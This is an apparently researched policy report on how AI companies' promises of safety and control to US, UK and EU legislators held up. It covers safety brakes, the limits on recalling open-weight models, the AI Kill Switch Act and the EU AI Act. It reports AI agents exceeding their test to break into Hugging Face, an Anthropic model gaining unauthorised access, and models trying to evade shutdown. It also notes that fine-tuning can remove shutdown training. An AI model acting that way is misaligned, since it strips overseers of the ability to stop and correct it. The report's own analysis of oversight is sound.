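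The same arithmetic supports the companies' defence. By OpenAI's estimate, 99.85 percent of weekly users have no conversation of this kind. If it failed 1 percent of the time, ChatGPT would still respond properly to nearly 1.5 million people a week who might be in danger, some of whom may have told nobody else. A company that made its chatbot refuse all discussion of suicide would avoid some terrible replies but also turn those people away.

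### Verdicts

Altman and Smith worded their claims carefully, and neither promised that a chatbot would never respond badly. "More likely to refuse" is a comparison, and "in most cases" and "typically" allow for exceptions.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 refuses harmful requests more often than comparable models (Altman) | Untestable | He named no rival models and no test |
| GPT-4 refuses content that encourages self-harm (Altman) | Held in part | OpenAI trained its models to do this, but later admitted that the safeguards could fail |
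| OpenAI designs one product to be safe for everybody, because children will use it (Altman) | Overtaken | OpenAI now has separate protections for under-18s |
| In most cases, people cannot use Bing's chatbot to cause harm (Smith) | Untestable | He gave no failure rate, and most of the later evidence concerns other chatbots |
| The safeguards will get better (Smith) | Held | Newer models did much better in Transluce's tests |

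Smith's "in most cases" was the most important qualification either witness gave. It could have meant one failure in every ten dangerous conversations or one in every ten thousand, and the senators needed to know which. They also needed to know whether Microsoft had tested single questions or conversations lasting hours, because OpenAI's later admission shows that a chatbot can do well on single questions and poorly in long conversations.

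## Whether an unsafe model can be stopped or recalled: Microsoft and Meta, 2023

If an AI model turns out to be unsafe, its developer may need to switch it off or recall it from everyone who has a copy. In the autumn of 2023, Brad Smith of Microsoft asked the US Senate to require "safety brakes" on some AI systems, and a House of Lords committee asked Meta and Microsoft whether they could recall an unsafe model.

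### Safety brakes for critical infrastructure

In May 2023, Smith called for brakes on AI that controls the electric grid, the water supply and similar systems, according to Gulf Today's *Microsoft chief calls for humans to rule AI safeguard critical infrastructure* (2023). He gave senators a detailed plan on 12 September, when he testified beside Bill Dally. Smith's *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023) compared the plan with the rules for lifts. Elisha Otis invented a brake that would catch a lift if its cables failed, and city building codes soon required one in every lift. In his spoken statement, Smith used the example of a household circuit breaker, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, which spells "safety brakes" as "safety breaks".

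Smith was recommending brakes and did not claim that anyone had built them. He wrote that relatively few AI systems yet had the kind of control over critical systems that would call for one, but that Congress should not use this as an excuse for delay. His plan had four parts:

1. Regulators would decide which systems needed brakes. They could start with highly capable AI that makes decisions affecting large networks, directs physical equipment, works at least partly on its own and could cause large-scale harm if it failed.
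2. Developers would build in brakes that could detect and avoid unintended consequences and could disengage or deactivate the system.
3. Deployers, the organisations that put the AI to use, would test and monitor it, and would have to prove that they could operate the brakes.
4. The AI would run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could step in if the brakes in the application failed.

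The licensing requirement would have suited Microsoft, which runs large data centres and can afford to comply. It also makes engineering sense, because a brake in the data centre may still work if the one in the application fails.

### What a brake needs in order to work

A brake on an AI system needs four things:

- Somebody, or some instrument, has to notice the fault in time.
- Somebody needs the authority to stop the system, and has to be willing to use it.
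- That person needs technical means that reach every running copy.
- The system has to stop when told to, and leave things safe once it has.

Smith's household example makes this look easier than it is. A circuit breaker measures only the electric current and automatically cuts the supply when the current gets too high. Smith's AI brake would have to detect "unintended behavior", which has no simple measure. Smith also admits in the same written statement that the most capable models can be hard to predict, and that in many cases developers can find the limits of the models' abilities only in practice, for example by releasing them to a controlled group of users. An engineer designing the brake would therefore not know in advance every fault it had to catch.

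Despite this difficulty, a brake could be of some use. Much like a circuit breaker, it could disconnect the AI whenever it crossed limits the grid operator had set on voltage and load, whatever the reason. It would stop an AI that was about to overload a power line, but not one that was secretly copying the operator's passwords.

Stopping an AI system can also do harm. A lift caught by its brake hangs safely in the shaft, but a power grid that suddenly loses its controller needs another immediately. Smith's four-part proposal does not mention a replacement controller.

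His plan also left out AI that did not run infrastructure. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking an internal hacking test and did not control physical equipment, so they would probably not have been among the systems he suggested regulating first. OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop them but did not learn in time what they were doing.

### Correcting Bing's chatbot

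At the same hearing, Smith gave an example of Microsoft correcting a model already in use. Senator Josh Hawley asked about the New York Times journalist whom Bing's chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith replied that Microsoft had released the chatbot to only 20,000 people at that point, and that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break it. "The next day we had fixed it," he said, without explaining what Microsoft had changed. He added that the industry was now fixing problems "in hours and days".

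Hawley objected that these repairs came after the fact, and that he did not want children to be Microsoft's "guinea pig". This is a reasonable objection to relying on repairs alone, because a quick repair does not help the person who has already run into the fault. But Smith's example does show that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can release it to a small group first and change it for all of them at once. OpenAI used the same power in 2025 to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

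### The recall question in the House of Lords

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into large language models and what the UK needed to do about them over the next one to three years. Its first hearing was on 12 September 2023, a few hours before Smith and Dally testified in Washington. Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president of policy and deputy chief privacy officer, and Owen Larter, a director of public policy at Microsoft, appeared on 14 November. The official transcript is the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

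Earlier that afternoon, the Bishop of Leeds had quoted Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce, as saying that a closed system offers "something closer to an off switch" than an open one. Sherman agreed that open models brought additional challenges and said companies needed to be thoughtful before releasing them. He wanted the discussion to focus on specific risks, and said a company might respond to one by withholding a model or limiting its release.

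The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, later asked directly about unsafe models: "Can you do something to stop it being deployed further or recall it ..." She also asked whether this was possible now and how it worked.

"It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used," Sherman replied. He then made three points:

- Companies should think about these questions before they release a model.
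- Organisations that deploy a model can adapt it for their purpose and filter its outputs, and Meta had published a guide for them with LLaMA, its family of language models.
- Acceptable-use policies, the law and the terms of the model's licence also limit what people may do with it.

Stowell, who was short of time, asked to move on unless there was "something really exciting that is different" to add, and Larter said, "Please."

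PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reported that the two men had "dodged the question almost entirely". This is a fair description of Sherman's answer. He was right that the answer depends on how a company has released its model, but he never said which models Meta could recall. Stowell had asked what happens after someone discovers that a model is unsafe, and much of Sherman's reply was about what companies should do beforehand.

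The headline is less fair to Larter, because the chair offered to move on before he had spoken. PC Gamer's article acknowledges that the session was pressed for time. Larter could still have said that Microsoft can withdraw a model it hosts. He was more useful on whether to publish the most capable future models at all. Earlier in the session he had said that companies needed to be very careful about doing so, because someone might misuse such a model for a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. Near the end he went further and said that publishing highly capable models that might pose a significant risk would probably be inappropriate.

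### Why nobody can recall a published model

A hosted model such as ChatGPT runs on the company's servers, so the company can block a user, switch to an older version or turn the model off, starting with the next message. An open-weight model runs on a computer that the user owns or rents. Nothing passes through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot cut off access.

| What the developer may need to do | Hosted model | Published open-weight model |
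|---|---|---|
| Stop every running copy | Yes, on the servers it controls | No |
| Cut off one dangerous user | Yes, though the user may open another account | No |
| Replace the model with a safer version | Yes, for everyone | Only for people who choose to download it |
| Prevent further copying | Yes, unless someone steals the parameters | Only from its own website |
| Find out who is using it | Partly, from accounts and records of use | Mostly not |

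In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. In early March, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete them from people's computers.

Sherman presented the same model to the Lords as a success for openness. He said LLaMA 1 had originally needed a great deal of computing power, but people outside Meta had since made it run on a laptop. He did not mention the leak. His example also weakens the common reassurance that the largest open models are too demanding for most people to run, since that may stop being true within months of a model's release.

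Dally told the Senate in September that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how anyone could know who was loading a model onto a device that was no longer online. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor testifying beside Dally and Smith, replied that there were limits to what anyone could ever know, and warned that trying to track every copy would take unprecedented surveillance.

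Adapted versions make a recall even harder. Meta released its next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 to anyone who accepted its licence. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September that his company had fine-tuned Llama 2 within days, and that people had downloaded its version about 300,000 times in the past month. If Meta had then needed to recall Llama 2 because of a dangerous fault, it would have had to trace copies of the original, of Stability AI's version and of every other company's adapted version.

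The comparison with an ordinary product recall also fails because users may not want to give up an unsafe model. A driver has every reason to return a car with faulty brakes, because the driver is in danger. But someone using a model to write malicious software wants to keep it, and may value it for the same ability that alarmed its developer.

Sherman's three measures can still reduce harm. Testing before release is the most important, because the developer can still decide not to release the model. Filters protect the customers of a company that chooses to install them. A licence lets Meta take legal action against a business that breaks its terms, but is little use against a person Meta can't identify. None of these measures can take a dangerous model back from someone who wants to misuse it.

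A data centre operator can partly restrict the models it hosts. Smith told Ossoff that Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centres so that customers could run open models there but not use them for certain kinds of harm. A cloud company can refuse to run a model whoever developed it, which matters most for models too large to run outside a data centre. It can no longer restrict a model once the customer moves it to another provider or to a private machine.

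Meta has since become more careful about what it publishes. Sherman had told the Lords that Meta was "not dogmatic" about openness and had already withheld a system for generating speech. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the risk. Later that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it made open. Both statements fit the technical facts better than Sherman's answer on recall, because they treat publication as irreversible.

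### Stability AI, IBM and the other witnesses

Brooks was the most candid company witness on this point, although his company's business depended on open models. He said people sometimes imagine that a closed model's problems go away when its developer shuts it off, but "you cannot just do that" with an open model. He said that once the genie was out of the bottle, it was out. Dally used the same image in Washington a few hours later.

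Brooks proposed several layers of protection instead of a switch. Developers could train a model to avoid unsafe behaviour before releasing it, companies that built chatbots on it could filter requests and replies, and social media platforms could detect harmful content before it spread. He wanted to treat three kinds of risk differently. Regulators would set minimum standards of reliability for sensitive uses such as financial advice, and the most powerful models would go through strict tests for dangerous abilities before release. He found deliberate misuse the hardest and admitted there was "no silver bullet" for it.

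Hogarth had just told the committee that malicious users had fine-tuned some open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. He called this kind of spread irreversible and said it made it harder to release a technology cautiously and in stages.

The best argument for open models is that a developer's off switch can endanger everyone who depends on the model. Brooks described a public body building a chatbot for the National Health Service. If it uses a hosted model, it gives up control of the service and may have to send its data to a company on the other side of the world. If it uses an open model, it can inspect the model, keep its data and, in his words, "retain control". He meant the customer's control over its own system, whereas Stowell had asked about the developer's power over everyone else's systems. An open model gives the customer more control because it gives the developer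 less, so no release policy can maximise both.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The risk that a foreign supplier will withdraw a model that summarises letters may well be greater than the risk that someone will misuse it, but misuse is the greater concern with a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. Larter and Hogarth argued for treating the most capable models separately for this reason. Sherman agreed that different risks needed different protection, but complained that nobody could agree on what counted as a frontier model.

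Peter Waggett, IBM's research director for the UK, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023 that IBM did not release technology to the public "unless we fully understand its consequences". He explained this in terms of guardrails, accountability and governance, and said that IBM's watsonx products had monitoring at every stage. Taken literally, his claim is much bolder than anything OpenAI, Microsoft or Nvidia had told the Senate, since all three had admitted that developers cannot foresee everything a model will do. Waggett may have meant only that IBM has a thorough approval process.

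Zoë Webster of BT, a telecoms company that used these models, described how a person stayed in charge. She said BT used the models to support decisions, and its staff checked AI-written code before using it. BT recorded how many lines they accepted, and she found the high rate encouraging. A high rate could mean either that the code was good or that staff were not checking it very closely.

The UK Parliament had also announced, in *Lords Committee to quiz OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha* (2023), that OpenAI would give evidence on 21 November. The transcript for that session lists only Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind and Jonas Andrulis of the German company Aleph Alpha.

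| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on safety brakes would keep infrastructure AI under human control at all times (Smith) | Untestable | Congress has not passed the law he described |
| Whether a company can recall a model depends on the technology and its use (Sherman) | Held | It is true, but he left out that Meta could not recall its published models |
| A developer cannot turn off an open model after releasing it (Brooks) | Held | People keep and run their own copies |
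| Open models can be safe (Brooks) | Untestable | He gave no standard of safety |
| IBM fully understands the consequences of what it releases (Waggett) | Untestable | He gave no test of full understanding |
| Microsoft's AI assistants are "not autopilots" (Larter) | Held for 2023 | The products he described helped people with their work and left them to decide what to use |

### The committee's outlook and what happened

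The committee's report, published in February 2024, found that the government's approach to AI focused too narrowly on safety and risked missing opportunities, according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). The committee wanted the government to do more to promote them while tackling near-term risks to security and society, and warned that a few technology firms could quickly take control of a critical market. Strasburger (2024), in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, told the House of Lords that the committee expected "epoch-defining changes" comparable to the invention of the internet.

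The three years that the inquiry considered end in early 2027, so most of the evidence is now available. The comparison with the internet looks reasonable, since more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. The committee was also right to treat security as a near-term problem. Its complaint that safety was getting too much attention has aged less well. In September 2023 Hogarth's taskforce had ten expert researchers. It later became the AI Security Institute, whose tests have produced some of the best independent evidence on whether models cheat or can copy themselves. The committee did not propose ending this work, though; it asked for a different balance.

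The witnesses' forecasts varied a good deal. Hogarth told the committee that AI was underhyped, because people find exponential growth hard to imagine. He added that researchers had already taught a language model to operate other software. Brooks expected language models to reason more accurately and to become critical infrastructure. Sherman expected progress in efficiency, translation and understanding images, and said that superintelligence was "pretty far away" by most accounts. Larter also emphasised images and other kinds of input, and expected safety testing methods to mature.

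Sherman and Larter were right about most of this, but neither mentioned agents when the committee asked about the most important developments of the next few years. The omission matters for recall because withdrawing a faulty chatbot stops further bad replies, but a company that stops an agent may also have to find out which files the agent changed, which messages it sent and whether it left other programs running. Some of this may be impossible to undo.

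### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a brake, or "kill switch", for AI, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that this came days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The sponsors had started work before that disclosure. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

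The draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service, a programming interface or a "similar mechanism", and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the model running, cut off users and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version.

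The department could order a company to act after what the draft calls a covered incident. This includes:

- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

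A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The government could act before anyone had been hurt, because the list includes concealment and loss of control even when they cause no damage.

| What a brake needs | Smith's plan, 2023 | Draft AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Brakes detect unintended consequences, and deployers monitor the system | Companies report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
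| Authority | Regulators choose the systems, and deployers operate the brakes | The government can order a shutdown |
| Technical means | Brakes in the application and the data centre | Ability to stop the model, cut off users and shut the system down |
| A system that stops | Developers design the system to disengage | Sabotage of a shutdown counts as an incident |

The bill grants more authority than Smith's plan and covers far more than infrastructure. Its notice requirement is weaker, because the draft contains no separate duty to monitor a model and the 15 days begin only when the company finds out. Using legal powers also takes staff and money. Several British regulators told a parliamentary committee that a lack of resources held them back more than a lack of powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

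The draft might not cover the incident that made it topical. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. The government could reply that the attack took place on another company's servers, outside the test. The draft's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports that reading, but a clear rule for agents that leave a test would be better than having to argue the point during an emergency.

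Open-weight models pose a bigger difficulty because the draft leaves unclear whether offering a model for download counts as a "similar mechanism". If it doesn't, a company that only publishes its models would not have the duty. If it does, the company would have to be able to shut down copies it cannot reach, which would effectively ban publishing the largest models. The draft directs the department to consider how companies make model parameters available when it updates the definitions, so officials might have to decide a question that Congress had avoided. Someone running a downloaded model at home would be exempt either way, because the revenue threshold excludes almost everyone except large companies.

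Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says a requirement to shut down models could be hard to implement because capable models have already been caught trying to avoid being switched off. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

### Microsoft's 2026 code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

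In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). This comparison suits an agent better than Smith's lift, which can only fall, because an employee with passwords can do many kinds of damage that look like ordinary work. Companies therefore limit what each employee can access and keep records of what they do.

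Smith's 2023 plan put the controls for stopping an AI system outside the model, in the application and the data centre. The draft code adds a requirement for the model's own behaviour, which could help when an outside control fails. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody yet knows how reliably its models will follow the code.

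Training a model to accept shutdown would also do little to solve the recall problem that Stowell raised. Microsoft can keep that training in place on its own servers and check that it works, but anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it, as Stability AI did with Llama 2 in a matter of days, and can undo the shutdown training along with the model's other safeguards.

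## What companies told European legislators about general-purpose AI

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before Sam Altman testified in Washington, so companies had a specific bill to argue about. Much of the argument was about where the risk in AI comes from. OpenAI told European officials in a written paper that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, because the danger depended on what people used it for. The official summaries of European Parliament hearings, by contrast, contain hardly any claims by AI companies about control.

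### Hearings in the European Parliament

The European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) held 30 hearings between September 2020 and March 2022 (Chiappetta, *Navigating the AI frontier*, 2023). On 30 September 2021 it heard from Jeremy Rollison, a senior director at Microsoft. Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021) records that he warned of data becoming concentrated in particular countries or companies and recommended sharing it more widely, but it records nothing from him about controlling AI. The minutes (European Parliament, *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 septembre 2021*, 2021) show that only three members spoke in the discussion with his four-person panel. Henna Virkkunen, later the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also attended.

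The clearest assurance came from Pieter Elands of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, who spoke about military systems in March 2021. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘The External Policy Dimensions of AI’* (2021) reports that he said an autonomous system stays within "the boundaries set by man, hence remaining controllable". He based this on what he called the orthogonality principle. In writing on AI safety, orthogonality usually means that a system's intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. A well-behaved system is therefore possible, but the principle doesn't show that engineers can reliably build one. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 crossed boundaries that people had set, so his claim does not hold for autonomous systems in general.

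At another hearing that month, a speaker warned that replacing slow-thinking humans with fast-thinking machines could raise productivity but might also mean "partially losing control over the outcome", according to the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and Competitiveness’* (2021), which does not name the speaker. The attack on Hugging Face bore out the warning.

Three summaries from a series of 30 hearings can't rule out that a company promised control, especially since summaries leave out most of what people say. But companies had little reason to make such promises, because the subjects were broad, several speakers shared each panel, and the hearings predated ChatGPT. A trade association could also speak for many companies at once. For example, Victoria Espinel, head of the software industry group BSA, appeared at a hearing on bias in November 2021, according to BSA's *Virtual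 Event* (2021).

Chiappetta records that at that hearing Kim Van Sparrentak, a Green member, asked whether some decisions should require a human who could explain and justify them, "rather than an algorithm with a human somewhere in the loop". The same question could have been put to Bill Dally two years later. A company can more easily promise that a person will be involved in a decision than that the person will understand it.

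Companies made more detailed arguments to the Commission. Google described itself as an "AI first company" in private meetings with officials, according to the 2023 report *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*. Lobbying the Commission was sensible because it drafts EU laws, but it left the public without an exchange like the one between Senator Blumenthal and Dally.

More recent parliamentary work has often treated control as a question of digital dependence. On 12 May 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, appeared before a French National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence and the risks to France's independence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). In June 2026 a *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) asked the European Parliament's leaders to create a permanent committee on AI and robotics, partly to improve parliamentary scrutiny.

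### OpenAI's paper to European officials

OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, OpenAI was worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, a category with strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper on the draft law to the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments.

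The paper was a written submission, not testimony, and no legislator questioned OpenAI about it in public. It became public in June 2023, when *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests.

OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. The company said it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might allow it to suggest text for a job advertisement that a person then reviewed. It could enforce such rules because customers reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface, which let the company review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse.

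OpenAI asked for four main changes to the drafts:

- **Misuse.** One draft exempted a developer that had ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking. It proposed exempting developers that regularly assessed the possible misuse of their systems and took reasonable steps to reduce it.
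- **Realistic content.** Two parliamentary committees had proposed treating a system as high-risk if it produced text that could pass for a person's, or convincing fake recordings of real people. OpenAI preferred to rely on rules about labelling AI content.
- **Safety updates.** OpenAI wanted to make changes that improved safety without a new official assessment each time. If a change turned out to be harmful, the company would reverse it and have it assessed before trying again.
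- **Schools and jobs.** OpenAI wanted the strict rules to cover decisions about people, such as grading or hiring, but not help with drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

Perrigo reported that the version of the Act Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the clause on realistic content and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same result, so OpenAI's paper may not have determined the outcome. OpenAI said it had written the paper because European policymakers asked for its views.

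The paper made a good point about misuse. A law that penalises companies for knowing about a danger gives them a reason not to investigate it. But Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He noted that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum.

### Does the risk lie in the model or its use?

Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that choose to apply AI to a high-risk purpose. IBM made a similar plea in Washington. At its best, the argument goes like this:

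1. The same model can help to write a job advertisement or reject an applicant. Only the second use can cost someone a job.
2. The business using the model knows whom it will affect and whether a person will check the result. The developer often knows neither.
3. The law should therefore put the duty on that business, which can add a check or decide not to use AI at all.
4. Treating the model itself as high-risk would impose the same costs on thousands of harmless uses without making the dangerous ones safer.

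This argument was largely persuasive for GPT-3 in 2022. The model returned text, and most of the serious harm it could do depended on somebody acting on that text. The argument also suited the developers, because it would shift legal duties to their customers.

It works less well when the fault is in the model. An employer can decide not to let AI choose its staff, but it can't retrain a model that flatters users or writes insecure code. If a thousand businesses build products on that model, all of those products may have the same fault, and only the developer can fix the model itself.

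OpenAI also predicted that "currently unknown high risk use cases will continue to emerge" and asked for a quick way to add them to the law. This candid prediction exposes a weakness in regulating AI by use. A list of dangerous uses will always be somewhat out of date, and a model's developer may be better placed than anyone else to notice the model's new capabilities.

OpenAI's assurance that it could oversee customers depended on keeping GPT-3 on its own servers. If the risk of open-weight models lies in how they are used, controlling that risk depends on users whom the developer can't identify.

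The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case for the argument. OpenAI had not released the research model mainly responsible for it, so no customer had chosen a dangerous use. Testing can fairly be counted as a use, since OpenAI chose to give capable agents a hacking task with reduced safeguards, but that makes the developer responsible for the kind of risk that the argument was meant to assign to others. The agents also did things that nobody had chosen to use them for.

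| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is not high-risk by itself (OpenAI, 2022) | Held | It returned text, and the harm depended mostly on what people did with it |
| Access through its interface lets OpenAI oversee how people use GPT-3 (2022) | Held in part | OpenAI could block customers it caught, but not foresee every abuse |
| With its safeguards, GPT-3's output "does not mislead people" (2022) | Held in part | The person using GPT-3 would usually know, but someone shown the text later might not |
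| Developers can adjust an AI's instructions so that it refuses to explain how to make dangerous substances (OpenAI to the Commission, March 2023) | Held in part | This often worked, but researchers found ways around the refusals |
| General-purpose models are not risky in themselves (the broader argument) | Overtaken | It was a fair account of GPT-3, but a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws is dangerous before any customer uses it |

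OpenAI made only the narrower claim about GPT-3. In the debate over the law, the argument had the effect of the broader one, because legislators were deciding how to treat all general-purpose models, including those companies had yet to build.

### How the AI Act answered

The final Act partly follows the companies' argument. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI* says that the Act does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk, because they have so many possible uses. The high-risk rules apply to systems intended for particular purposes, such as choosing job applicants.

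But the Act also places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, in two tiers that Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, describe. All of these developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have to do more:

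- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

A systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most powerful models and could seriously affect the EU because of the models' reach or the harm they might do to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is this powerful if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that, so OpenAI was right about GPT-3 even by the standards of the law that followed.

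One phrase in the Act departs from the argument about use by requiring developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development or release, as well as its use. A company cannot meet that duty just by listing forbidden uses in its terms of service. It also has to find out what the model can do and whether it can keep the model under control.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call this a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but question how enforceable it is. One practical reason for doubt is that the regulated company does most of the assessment and knows far more about the model than any official does.

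### The code of practice and who signed it

The Act contains little detail on how to carry out these assessments. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill the gap, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

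That chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Two years after Dally called uncontrollable AI science fiction, many of the largest developers agreed to check for it routinely. The code's manipulation risk is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

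Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it another way. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, that some 26 companies were among the first to sign.

| Company | Decision | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed the whole code | Said it had long supported workable rules that let people benefit safely from AI |
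| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI | Signed the whole code | Reasons varied |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Said it supported AI safety but called other parts overreach |
| Meta | Refused | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it was still subject to the AI Act. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed the code either.

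OpenAI now describes its signature as evidence of leadership. In a January policy paper, OpenAI (2026) said it was the first American developer to sign, and welcomed the Commission's steps to ease deadlines for local companies. Its position had changed less than this might suggest. In 2022 it offered to look for misuse and reduce the risks in return for an exemption. By 2025 the law required the largest developers to do something similar without exempting them.

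### Grok and the sexualised images

xAI, a signatory of the safety chapter, soon faced a scandal that tested how well it controlled its chatbot, Grok. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X, which belonged to the same company as xAI, asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

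On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, who could still make the images. On 14 January, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. Both announcements came after the images had spread around the world.

On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them to its network in the EU. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August.

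In defense of the argument about use, users did ask for these images, and the same tool could edit a holiday photograph harmlessly. But xAI decided which requests Grok would accept, and X published the answers. Other companies had chosen differently. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI told European officials that it prohibited its image generator from producing pictures of specific individuals, though it was looking for ways to permit harmless ones. The risk from Grok came from users, the model and the product's design, and the company could have reduced it by changing the model or the design.

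X offered image editing in Grok without an adequate safeguard. It had the means to prevent these images from the beginning but restricted Grok only after a public outcry.

### The first test of the AI Act's rules

On 14 October 2026 Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI and requested information on security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were not enough.

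"AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," Virkkunen said. It is less clear whether the Act gives her the power to require this during a company's internal tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. This favours OpenAI, which never intended to release the model mainly responsible. But the duty to assess systemic risks includes those that come from development, so the Commission could argue that a company with powerful models already on the market must take the dangers of testing their successors seriously. If that argument succeeds, the AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

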